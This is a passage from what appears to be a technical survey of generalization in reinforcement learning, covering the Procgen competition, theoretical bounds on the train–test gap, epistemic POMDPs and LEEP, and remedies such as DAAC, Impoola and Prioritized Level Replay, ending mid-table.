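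Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing on environments drawn at random from a probability distribution. In the *open* version, designers know the distribution and can sample from it while they tune their methods, as anyone can with Procgen. This is fine if the distribution is the one people care about, but designers may fit its peculiarities if it is only a rough substitute. The *secret* version therefore hides the distribution and gives designers a fixed set of examples. A trusted third party must keep the distribution hidden until it has tested every method, so Whiteson and colleagues considered this version practical mainly for one-off competitions.

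Whiteson and colleagues showed that testing on new variants of a problem, rather than on a single fixed problem, changes which methods look useful. They created variants of three classic control problems by rescaling the agent's measurements in different ways. One algorithm used a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and another adjusted the range as it learned. After tuning both on 25 variants, they tested them on 100 new ones. The adjustable algorithm did much better and roughly matched one that received the correct range in advance. In a single fixed problem, a designer could find the right range by trial and error, so adjusting it during learning would have brought no benefit. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour the adjustable method.

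### The secret games of the 2020 competition

The Procgen competition at NeurIPS 2020 came close to the secret version. OpenAI, one of the organisers, announced that agents would play the 16 public games and four secret ones made for the competition. Mohanty and colleagues, who include the organisers, later named the secret games as Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone.

Entrants submitted the code that trains an agent, and the organisers ran it separately for each game, including the secret ones, so no agent had to play a game it had never seen. In the generalization track, the code could use 200 levels and 8 million steps per game, and the trained agent then played 1,000 randomly drawn levels. The organisers used these levels to test whether the agent had memorized its training set, and used the secret games to test whether entrants had tuned their method too closely to the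 public ones.

The secret games gave only partial protection. Caterpillar already counted for half of each submission's score in the first round, so entrants could adjust their code to it without seeing it. In the final evaluation, all 20 games counted equally, so the secret games made up a fifth of the total score.

The winning entry reached a mean normalized return of 0.61 in the generalization track, against 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. The second-placed team scored 0.53, also with PPO, after searching extensively for better settings, enlarging the network and adding L2 regularization. PPO with these changes therefore achieved most of the winner's improvement over the baseline. When a new method beats an untuned baseline, much of its advantage may come from similar tuning, especially if its developers put less effort into the baseline.

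Mohanty and colleagues report that the final score was the best of three training runs, although the host platform, AIcrowd, had announced that it would be an average. Taking the best run favors methods whose results vary more between runs. If runs follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over 20 games probably kept this effect small, but it could still have changed the order of the fourth and fifth teams, which were only 0.004 apart. Wulfe, in *NeurIPS 2020 Procgen Competition*, reports finishing second in generalization, but the competition paper ranks that team first, and neither account explains the difference.

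The published ranking averages scores from the public and secret games together, so readers can't tell from it whether the entrants had overfitted to the public ones. A lower score on the secret games wouldn't establish overfitting either, since those games might be harder. A better check would compare how far each entry beat the PPO baseline on the 16 public games with how far it beat the same baseline on the four secret ones.

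## Theory: why a finite set of levels misleads an agent

A standard result in statistics limits how far an agent's training return can exceed its return on new levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that the *n* training levels are independent draws from the generator, and that training picks a policy from a finite set $P$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ in the set satisfies

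$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln|P| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of policies in the set. The square root is a penalty for having chosen the policy after seeing the levels.

### A guarantee for every policy at once

For a policy fixed before the levels are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of its average return on *n* levels exceeding its true return by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $|P|$ policies, the probability that this happens for at least one is at most $|P|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the penalty in the formula.

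For a single policy, 500 levels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is only about 0.055. This case applies to a held-out test, because training is over before the agent meets the test levels. But if it takes 10,000 bits to describe a policy, the set contains $2^{10{,}000}$ policies and the penalty is about 2.6. Returns can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 347,000 levels. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to describe, and would need over a billion levels for the same penalty.

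Real agents do far better than the bound guarantees. With 500 CoinRun levels, the IMPALA network's gap was 0.19 on this scale. The bound's penalty halves each time the number of levels quadruples. Between 1,000 and 4,000 levels, the smaller Nature network's gap also roughly halved, but IMPALA's fell to a seventh of its size. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit.

The bound is so loose because it covers every policy the network could represent, including those that memorize everything, however unlikely training is to find them. For example, the convolutional networks that memorized arbitrary rewards in 1,000 mazes generalized almost perfectly when trained on 1,000 normal mazes instead. The set of possible policies was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

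A similar guarantee holds for infinite sets of policies. *PEGASUS* (2013), which compares policies on a fixed sample of random scenarios, reliably estimates the performance of every policy in the set at once if the set has a low *VC dimension*. When there are two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest group of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of choices. The guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, but it is weak for networks that can memorize 1,000 arbitrary mazes.

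Another approach is to measure how much the trained policy depends on its particular training levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) points out that the *mutual information* between the policy and the training data limits the gap. Roughly, this is how much someone could learn about the training levels by inspecting the policy. In one version of the bound, the gap averaged over possible training sets is at most $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $I$ is the information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). If training on $n = 500$ levels left only 10 bits of information about them in the policy, the average gap would be at most 0.083.

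This bound allows for networks that could memorize their levels but don't. However, the information in a trained network is hard to measure, and the bound doesn't explain why training would leave so little information in the network. According to *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020), it is an open question how networks that can memorize their levels still learn policies that generalize.

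### When memorizing earns the most reward

Bertran and colleagues treat each training level as an *instance*, a fixed rule that gives the outcome of every possible sequence of actions. The tree that Brute built for an Atari game recorded part of such a rule. In Procgen's Chaser, an agent that has recognised a training level can predict the enemies' next turn, even if that turn is unpredictable over all possible seeds.

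Suppose a monster comes from the left or the right with equal probability, depending on the level's seed. An agent that waits to see the monster always survives, but loses some time and earns 0.9 on any level. An agent that has memorized the monster's side in each training level dodges immediately and earns 1. On a new level it has to guess, and earns 0.5 on average. Training favours the second agent, so a better training algorithm would lead to worse performance on new levels.

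Bertran and colleagues proved a general version of this. A policy that uses its past observations only to work out the current state of the game may do worse on the training levels than the best policy for those levels, which may in turn do worse on new levels. They compare following the best training policy to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart takes risks that would be foolish on a first visit. With more training levels, more of them match what the agent has seen so far in an episode, so what happens next becomes as unpredictable as it is over all seeds.

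An agent can recognise a level by its appearance, such as the background, or by what happens in it, so hiding the appearance is not enough to prevent recognition. Zisselman and colleagues tested an extreme case, a version of Procgen's Maze in which the walls and the goal are invisible. An agent with memory can still locate the walls by trying to move, and can use their positions to identify which training maze it is in. After training on 128 mazes, their agent solved 85% of them but did about as well as random play on new ones. Agents often need memory to infer what they can't see, but they can also use it to identify the level.

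### Uncertainty as hidden information

Training can favour the wrong strategy even when the agent sees everything it needs. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right one. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns more reward. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows instead.

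The map leaves nothing out, so in the usual sense the robot faces a fully observed problem. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read maps in general, because several rules fit all the maps it has seen. Ghosh and colleagues describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible environments, $p(M \mid D)$, where $D$ is the evidence from the training levels. Each $M$ is a complete account of how all levels work, including unseen ones. They then imagine that every episode begins by drawing one $M$ from this distribution and hiding it from the agent. The expected return on new levels is

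$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr]$$

provided that the real environment comes from the distribution the agent assumed before it saw any evidence. They call the imagined problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the missing part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The best policy for this problem is also the best policy for new levels, given the evidence, and it can differ from the best policy for the training levels.

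A guessing game shows the difference. An agent sees a picture and must name its label, and it keeps guessing until it is right. For a new picture, it considers three labels possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If these probabilities are accurate, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Right at the first guess | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the likeliest label | 50% | infinite, as half of the episodes never end |
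| Guess uniformly at random | 33% | 3 |
| Draw each guess from the three probabilities | 38% | 3 |
| Draw each guess in proportion to the square roots | 36% | 2.9 |
| Start with the likeliest label and eliminate wrong ones | 50% | 1.7 |

On a training picture, the agent knows the label, so repeating its top guess works perfectly. Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that on a new picture, the same policy either succeeds at once or fails forever, whereas random guessing eventually succeeds. Elimination tries the labels from most to least likely without repeating any. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses on average, and Ghosh and colleagues proved that no strategy has a lower average.

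An agent can eliminate labels only if it remembers its earlier guesses. Without that memory, it has to draw every guess from the same probabilities $q_i$, and it takes $1/q_i$ guesses on average to reach label *i*. If $p_i$ is the probability that label *i* is correct, the expected number of guesses is $\sum_i p_i/q_i$. Setting $q_i = p_i$ makes every term equal to 1, so an agent that guesses from its own probabilities $p_i$ needs 3 guesses on average, no better than uniform guessing. The sum is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

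Ghosh and colleagues tried the game with 10,000 training pictures of clothing in ten categories and a limit of 20 guesses. A DQN agent learned to repeat one label for each picture. Two other agents matched it on the training pictures and did better on new ones. One switched to random guesses after its first mistake, and the other eliminated labels that had failed. The eliminating agent used a separately trained classifier, so part of its advantage could come from better first guesses. The random-guessing agent used DQN's own first guess, so it is the cleaner comparison.

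A wrong turn in a new maze is similar to a wrong guess, which gives a theoretical reason why Keshari's Miner agents scored much better when they sampled their actions than when they were greedy. But randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain. On a route with ten forks, where the exit is at either the far left or the far right, an agent without memory should choose at random at the first fork and then keep going the same way, which succeeds in half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, it succeeds in only about 19%. A training method that rewards randomness everywhere rewards it even at forks where the agent should keep going the same way. Ghosh and colleagues proved that in longer versions of this problem, the resulting policy can be almost as bad as random play.

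They also proved that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment the agent considers possible and still be worse than random play. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of these environments and loses 200 per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the environments but loses about 1 point per step on average. An agent that chooses between the two at random loses only half as much. The example depends on the rare loss being very large. If returns lie between 0 and 1, as they do when the only prize is a coin, a policy that is optimal in 99% of the possible environments is on average at most 0.01 below the best policy. The result therefore matters more for robots that can break things than for CoinRun.

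### An ensemble that hedges

Nobody can calculate the exact distribution over environments for a game played from images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains four policies with PPO. Each has its own random sample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement, so a trick that works in one sample may fail in another. The agent plays the combined policy

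$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \max_i \pi_i(b \mid s)}$$

and during training, each of the four incurs a penalty for differing from it. Suppose that three policies give 90% to going left and 10% to going right, while the fourth has the opposite preference. The largest value is 90% for both actions, so the agent goes either way with equal probability. Averaging would give 70% to left. If all four agree on 90% for left, the agent goes left 90% of the time.

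Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large gaps in performance between training and new levels. On new levels, LEEP scored clearly better than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. This did not happen with LEEP. The penalty for disagreement seems to matter, because an ensemble without it beat PPO in Maze but fell short of LEEP. Replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the scores.

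These results fit the theory, but the method works in few games. Zisselman and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, ran LEEP on all 16 with its published code and settings. These are some of the mean returns from ten runs of 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | LEEP, training | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
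| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

LEEP had the higher mean on new levels in only three of the 16 games. In Heist the improvement is substantial, because PPO scored below the random floor of about 3.2 that Keshari measured and LEEP scored above it. In Miner and StarPilot, LEEP hardly learned the training levels, so its low scores there aren't a failure to generalize. One likely reason it learned so little is that its four policies share the training steps that PPO uses for one. Ghosh and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength on Maze alone. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the epistemic POMDP itself, which LEEP approximates only crudely with four samples.

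### Whether one policy can be best on every level

Training levels and new levels would conflict less if a single policy were optimal on all of them. Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should guarantee such a policy exists. This is easy in image classification, because a picture of a dog has the same label whichever other pictures are in the set.

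A reinforcement learning benchmark can break the principle by varying something the agent can't observe. Suppose the strength of gravity differs between levels of a simulated robot task, and the agent sees only the position and speed of each joint. The same observation then requires different actions in different levels, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be optimal in all of them. A policy with the highest average return still exists, and Irpan and Song accept that this may be enough if the aim is robustness. A designer can restore the principle by adding the strength of gravity to the observation or giving the agent a memory from which to infer it.

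Irpan and Song say the principle holds for levels that differ only in their random seed. Their example is a set of robot tasks in which the seed sets only the starting position, so a policy that is optimal from every position is optimal for every seed. The argument doesn't extend to seeds that also determine later events. In the monster example, the best play on each level requires knowing in advance which side the monster will be on, so no policy can play every level optimally unless something on the screen reveals the side.

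Irpan and Song emphasise that even when the principle holds, a policy with the highest possible training return need not be optimal in every level. In the linear control problem of Song, Jiang and colleagues, for example, infinitely many policies are perfect in training, but only one remains perfect in a new level.

### Similar environments that are still hard

Finding the shared policy can also be very expensive, even with an unlimited supply of levels. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied this for environments that have the same states and actions, last *H* steps and pay a total reward of at most 1. If the rewards of any two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ at each step, and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, then a policy's returns in the two satisfy

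$$\bigl|J_1(\pi) - J_2(\pi)\bigr| \le H\,(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If the environments have identical transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.001 per step, a policy's returns over 100 steps differ by at most 0.1 between environments. The agent can then train in one environment and use the learned policy in all of them.

The problem can become extremely hard once the rewards differ by about $1/H$ per step. Malik and colleagues constructed a family of environments that looks favourable in every other way. All of them have the same deterministic transitions, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment. A simple search quickly solves any single environment, the agent can try any action in any state without having to play its way there, and drawing new environments costs nothing. Yet in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of

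$$\min\bigl(|A|^H,\; 2^d\bigr)$$

trials to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best simple policy's. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, *d* is the number of features that describe a state and action, and a "simple" policy scores actions by a weighted sum of those features. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about $10^{15}$ trials. The environments form a tree in which every sequence of actions is a separate path, and solving one of them gives no clue to the path that works in all.

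So even if a policy that is optimal from the start of every level exists, it can be practically impossible to find. However, the environments are less similar than they sound, because the total reward is at most 1 and a difference of $1/H$ at each of *H* steps can add up to the whole return.

The task becomes manageable under a stronger condition, in which one policy is close to optimal from *every* state in every environment. Malik and colleagues proved this for environments that share the same deterministic transitions. Their algorithm fixes one action at a time. At each step, it tries every action in many sampled environments, estimates the best return still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average estimate.

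Without the stronger condition, this average can mislead. Suppose one action leads to a junction where going left earns 1 and going right earns 0 in half of the environments, and the reverse in the other half. Another action leads to a corridor that always earns 1. The best achievable return averages 1 for both actions, but a fixed choice at the junction averages only 0.5. The stronger condition excludes such junctions because no single choice there is close to optimal in both halves.

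With two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the algorithm needs about 2 million sampled environments per step, far fewer than $10^{15}$. Malik and colleagues describe this as a result for a toy setting, several steps removed from practice. It doesn't cover CoinRun, where a new seed changes the map and therefore the transitions. Their hardness result proves that some families of similar environments are intractable, but experiments show that CoinRun isn't one of them, since agents trained on enough levels can get the coin in almost every new one.

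In CoinRun-Platforms, the training return rose as the training set grew beyond 1,600 levels. For a fixed set of policies, the best achievable training return can, on average, only fall or stay the same as the number of levels grows, because one policy has to suit more of them. The agents with fewer levels must therefore have been far from the best policy for their own training set. Most of the theory in this section leaves out this effect because it compares the best policy for the training levels with the best policy for all levels, without accounting for the difficulty of finding either.

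### New levels from the same generator

All these guarantees assume that the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Irpan and Song restrict their discussion to this case, and Malik and colleagues also draw the test environment from the training distribution. Ghosh and colleagues allow the agent to be uncertain about how unseen levels work, but their result requires the agent's initial assumptions to cover the real environment.

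If the distribution does change, returns between 0 and 1 can fall by at most the *total variation distance* between the old distribution *p* and the new one *q*:

$$\bigl|J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|q(c) - p(c)\bigr|$$

Replacing a tenth of the levels with a new kind lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.1. Moving from an even mixture of three difficulties to only hard levels could lower it by up to 0.67. If the generator never makes any of the test levels, such as CoinRun levels with the coin somewhere else, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

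## What narrows the gap, and what that says about its causes

Any method for narrowing the generalization gap rests on a guess about what causes it. If agents overfit because they recognise levels by their backgrounds, for example, covering parts of the image should help. But the gap may shrink only because the method made the agent worse at its training levels, so a smaller gap alone doesn't confirm the guess. Similarly, a higher return on new levels may only mean that the agent learns faster, without overfitting any less.

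In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) reported returns on both training and held-out levels for eight methods. They followed Procgen's easy protocol, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, and ran each method ten times. The table gives the scores over all 16 games as percentages of PPO's.

| Method | What it changes | Training levels | New levels |
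|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | adds a network with random weights | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | limits the information that passes through the network | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | trains on blends of several images | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | chooses which levels to practise | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | alters the images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | trains the policy and the return predictions in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
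| DAAC | keeps return predictions out of the policy network | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | adds to DAAC a penalty for encoding progress through the level | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG (Phasic Policy Gradient), which was designed to learn from fewer steps rather than to generalize, had the highest score on the training levels. Suppose PPO earns 10 points on a game's training levels and 6 on new levels. PPG's average improvements would raise those scores to 14.5 and 9.1. The agent would do much better on new levels, but the gap would grow from 4 points to more than 5. The improvements of DAAC, one of Raileanu and Fergus's own methods, would raise PPO's scores to 13.1 and 9.7, shrinking the gap to 3.4. Much of PPG's success therefore seems to come from faster learning, while DAAC also reduces overfitting.

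### Restricting the network and altering the image

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of 500 levels and tried four techniques from supervised learning. The standard IMPALA network gets the coin in 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones, so almost all the room for improvement is on new levels.

L2 regularization and dropout both noticeably reduced the gap. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million, but dropout still had the smaller effect. The best settings were mild, with an L2 penalty of $10^{-4}$ and a dropout rate of 10%.

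The third technique covers several random rectangles in each image with random colours, so the agent can't depend on any one patch of the screen. The fourth, *batch normalization*, rescales the outputs of each layer using their average and spread in the current batch of images. The same image therefore produces slightly different outputs in different batches, which acts as mild noise during training. Both techniques improved performance on new levels.

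Combining the random rectangles, batch normalization and L2 regularization worked only slightly better than using one of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the techniques may address similar causes of overfitting. This is plausible because all three make it harder for the agent to rely on fine details of the training images. Alternatively, the remaining failures may happen in situations that the 500 training levels don't cover and these techniques can't supply.

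Also, a method that works in one game may not work in others. Rand-FM and IBAC-SNI, both designed to improve generalization, similarly restrict or disturb the network. Over all 16 Procgen games, IBAC-SNI did about as well as plain PPO, and Rand-FM did worse.

### Larger networks, and a smaller one that generalizes better

In early experiments, larger networks generalized better, the opposite of what we would expect if agents overfit because their networks have room to memorize. IMPALA-LARGE, which generalized best in CoinRun, has five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut connection) instead of the standard network's three, and twice as many channels in each layer. Cobbe and colleagues found that making the network even larger helped little more.

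In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues made the layers of the IMPALA network two and four times as wide, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. After training on 500 levels, the wider networks did better on new levels, although the improvement was much larger in some games than in others. The small Nature network almost completely failed to train. But wider networks also learned faster on an unlimited supply of levels, where there is no fixed set to memorize, so at least part of their advantage does not come from reduced overfitting.

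Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, accidentally found an improvement that uses fewer weights. A programming mistake had removed nearly all the weights from one layer of an IMPALA network, and the agent still played well.

The convolutional part of the network ends in a set of small grids called *feature maps*. Each map records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each of 8 × 8 places on the screen. The standard network feeds all these numbers into a fully connected layer. With 64 maps, the layer receives 4,096 numbers and holds 73% of the network's 1.44 million weights. Impoola replaces each map $x_c$ with its average:

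$$y_c = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} x_c(i,j)$$

The layer then receives only 64 numbers, and the whole network shrinks to 0.41 million weights. The average keeps how strongly a pattern appears but not where it appears. The agent can still use relative positions, because a pattern can be something like a smaller fish just to the right of the player.

After training on 200 easy levels, Impoola and IMPALA scored almost equally on those levels, but Impoola did better on new ones. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new levels, with 35% fewer weights. In the hard setting, Impoola also did better on the training levels, so there it improved learning in general.

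To find out why, Trumpp and colleagues took images from BigFish, shifted all the fish together by up to 8 pixels, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The IMPALA agent's probabilities changed a lot, and the Impoola agent's changed much less. Impoola's advantage was also largest in games where the character moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character, IMPALA did better on easy levels, especially early in training. These results fit the earlier finding that fully connected networks generalized poorly in mazes because they had to learn an object's value separately for each cell.

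A version that averages each quarter of a map separately, which keeps some information about position, scored between IMPALA and Impoola in games where the character moves around the screen, as the explanation predicts. But its number of weights also falls between theirs, so the result doesn't show whether position or layer size matters more. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that spreading weights more evenly through the network contributes to the improvement.

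### Randomness in CoinRun and in the mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starts did little to prevent overfitting in their grid mazes. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that added randomness helped more than any of the four regularization techniques they tested.

They added it in two ways, again with 500 training levels. In one set of runs, the game replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. In the other, they left the game alone and increased PPO's *entropy bonus*. Roughly speaking, PPO maximizes

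$$J(\pi) + k_H\, H(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $H$ is the entropy of the policy and $k_H$ is a small weight, 0.01 in the ordinary agents. A larger $k_H$ rewards the policy for keeping several actions likely. Both kinds of randomness helped about equally. The agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2 regularization, because the randomness slowed their learning.

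The kind of noise may explain the contrast with the mazes. Sticky actions barely moved the maze agents off their routes, but a random action in CoinRun can send the character into a monster. An agent that clears every obstacle by only a few pixels will often die this way, so training favours leaving a wider margin. That margin should also help on a new level, where the agent's timing is less exact.

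The games also differ in how much random actions vary the training data. A maze has few cells to stand in, so random actions show the agent little that it hasn't already seen. CoinRun shows only the area around the character, whose position and speed take many more values, so random actions lead to images that the agent would otherwise never have seen in the same 500 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues expected randomness to help less in games that are already highly random. This can't explain why it helped less in the mazes, because the mazes are predictable unless the experimenters add noise.

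A higher entropy bonus may also help at test time, because some randomness in the policy can free an agent that is stuck on an unfamiliar level. The agent might then do better without having memorized any less. Testing the same agents with greedy actions would help separate this effect from reduced memorization.

These explanations are all after the fact. The maze study used A3C and the CoinRun study used PPO, and neither study tested the other's kind of noise in its own game. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining randomness with the other techniques, and couldn't identify why.

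### Predicting the return by recognising the level

PPO compares the result of each action with a predicted return, so its network produces two outputs from each image, the policy and the *value*, which is a prediction of the return from that point on. The two outputs usually share all but the last layers of the network. Raileanu and Fergus argue that this sharing makes the policy more likely to memorize the training levels.

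They illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal somewhere to its right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of character, platform and bombs, one against a black background and the other against a blue one. The best action is to move right in both. But a trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two opening screens are

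$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

On the opening screen, nothing relevant to play shows how long the level is. The network can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, for example from its background. Training to reduce the prediction error therefore makes the shared layers represent the background. The policy uses the same layers, so it may also come to depend on the background and choose a wrong action in a new level with different artwork.

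In the monster example in the previous section, an agent memorized its levels because this earned it more reward. In Ninja, the best action is the same whatever the background, so knowing the background earns the agent no extra reward, and the memorization is a side effect of how PPO learns.

Raileanu and Fergus tracked the value predictions of one PPO agent, trained on 200 levels, through a whole Ninja level. The predicted value rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, although the screen didn't show how far away the goal was. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern. They also found that, among agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors tended to score higher on new levels. This correlation is only weak evidence that sharing a network hurts generalization. More training levels make values harder to memorize and also improve generalization,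 so value errors and scores would rise together even if sharing a network were harmless.

Changing the network is a better test. The obvious remedy, two entirely separate networks, fails because the policy's own updates are too noisy to teach it useful features from images. Value prediction normally supplies a steadier signal. DAAC therefore gives the policy network something else to predict, the *advantage*:

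$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the situation *s*, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action *a* in *s*. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the return by about 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one. This difference of 0.0003 is much smaller than the 0.25-point difference between the values of the opening screens, so the network gains very little accuracy by recognising the level. A separate network still predicts the values, and it can memorise levels without affecting the policy.

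IDAAC adds a second network that takes the policy network's internal features for two images from one episode and predicts which image came first. Training adjusts the features to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which removes information about progress through the level. The addition raised the average score on new levels by 1.4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

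In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tried two halfway versions of DAAC. One used a separate value network but still trained the policy network to predict values. The other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels, so predicting advantages isn't enough if the policy's features are still trained to predict values. They also did worse on the training levels, which means DAAC's benefit doesn't come only from less memorization.

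PPG is harder to reconcile with the theory. It periodically trains its policy network to predict values, and its predictions follow much the same straight line as PPO's. Yet it scored 152 on new levels, not far below DAAC's 162. Sharing may therefore do less harm when it is done carefully, or PPG's faster learning may offset the harm. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps. They expect the largest benefit in games where the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length.

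### Choosing which levels to practise

Prioritized Level Replay changes neither the network nor the images. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, gave their agents the usual 200 levels and varied only how often each one came up. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose between a new level and one the agent has already played. If it has played 50 of the 200, the probability of a replay is 50/200, or 25%. Once it has played all 200, every episode is a replay.
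2. For a new level, pick an unplayed one at random. For a replay, draw a level using the probabilities below.
3. Let the agent play the level, and give the level a score equal to the average size of the errors in the agent's value predictions.
4. Store the score and the number of the episode, and train the agent on the episode as usual.

The probability of replaying level *i* is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

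where $\text{rank}_i$ is the level's place when the scores are in descending order, *c* is the current episode and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played the level. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. The second term, with weight $\rho$, favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, because their scores are out of date.

Suppose there are three levels, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The agent last played the top-ranked level one episode ago, the second-ranked level three episodes ago and the third-ranked level six episodes ago. The scores alone would give the levels probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. Including the second term changes these to about 50%, 28% and 22%.

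Large prediction errors are a sign that a level is at the limit of the agent's ability. This fits Tan and colleagues' later finding that PPO's loss was largest on moderately difficult levels.

In 10 of the 16 Procgen games, the method significantly improved performance on new levels. In Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, it raised the average score on training levels by only 7% but the score on new levels by 28%. The agents had the same 200 levels as in ordinary training, so the gap depends on how the agent divides its time among the levels as well as on how many there are. Part of the benefit may come from spending less time on memorized levels. A network that has memorized a level's value predicts it with little error, so the algorithm replays that level less often.

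Jiang and colleagues also combined their method with UCB-DrAC, which alters the images, and improved the return on new levels by more than 76% over the standard baseline. In a later comparison by Raileanu and Fergus, their method alone improved it by 28% and UCB-DrAC alone by 40%. These numbers come from different studies, but the two improvements seem to add up almost completely, unlike those from the regularization techniques in CoinRun. This suggests that altering images and choosing levels address largely different causes of the gap.

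### Practice in imagined levels

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied level replay to agents that never played the real game during training. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million time steps of expert, mediocre and random agents playing 200 levels. On these recordings they trained a *world model*, a network that generates the next image from the last four images and actions. A second network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends.

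The new agent then trained inside the world model for 5 million steps. Each imagined episode began from a recorded image and lasted between 5 and 22 steps. The starting image and length were random in half of the episodes, and in the rest a version of Prioritized Level Replay chose them from earlier episodes, based on how far the results had exceeded the agent's predictions. The table compares this method with choosing every starting image and length at random, on new levels of the real games. The last column gives the score of an agent trained without images, which Procgen's normalized return sets to zero.

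| Game | Random practice | With level replay | Trained without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.36 | 6.20 | 5.0 |
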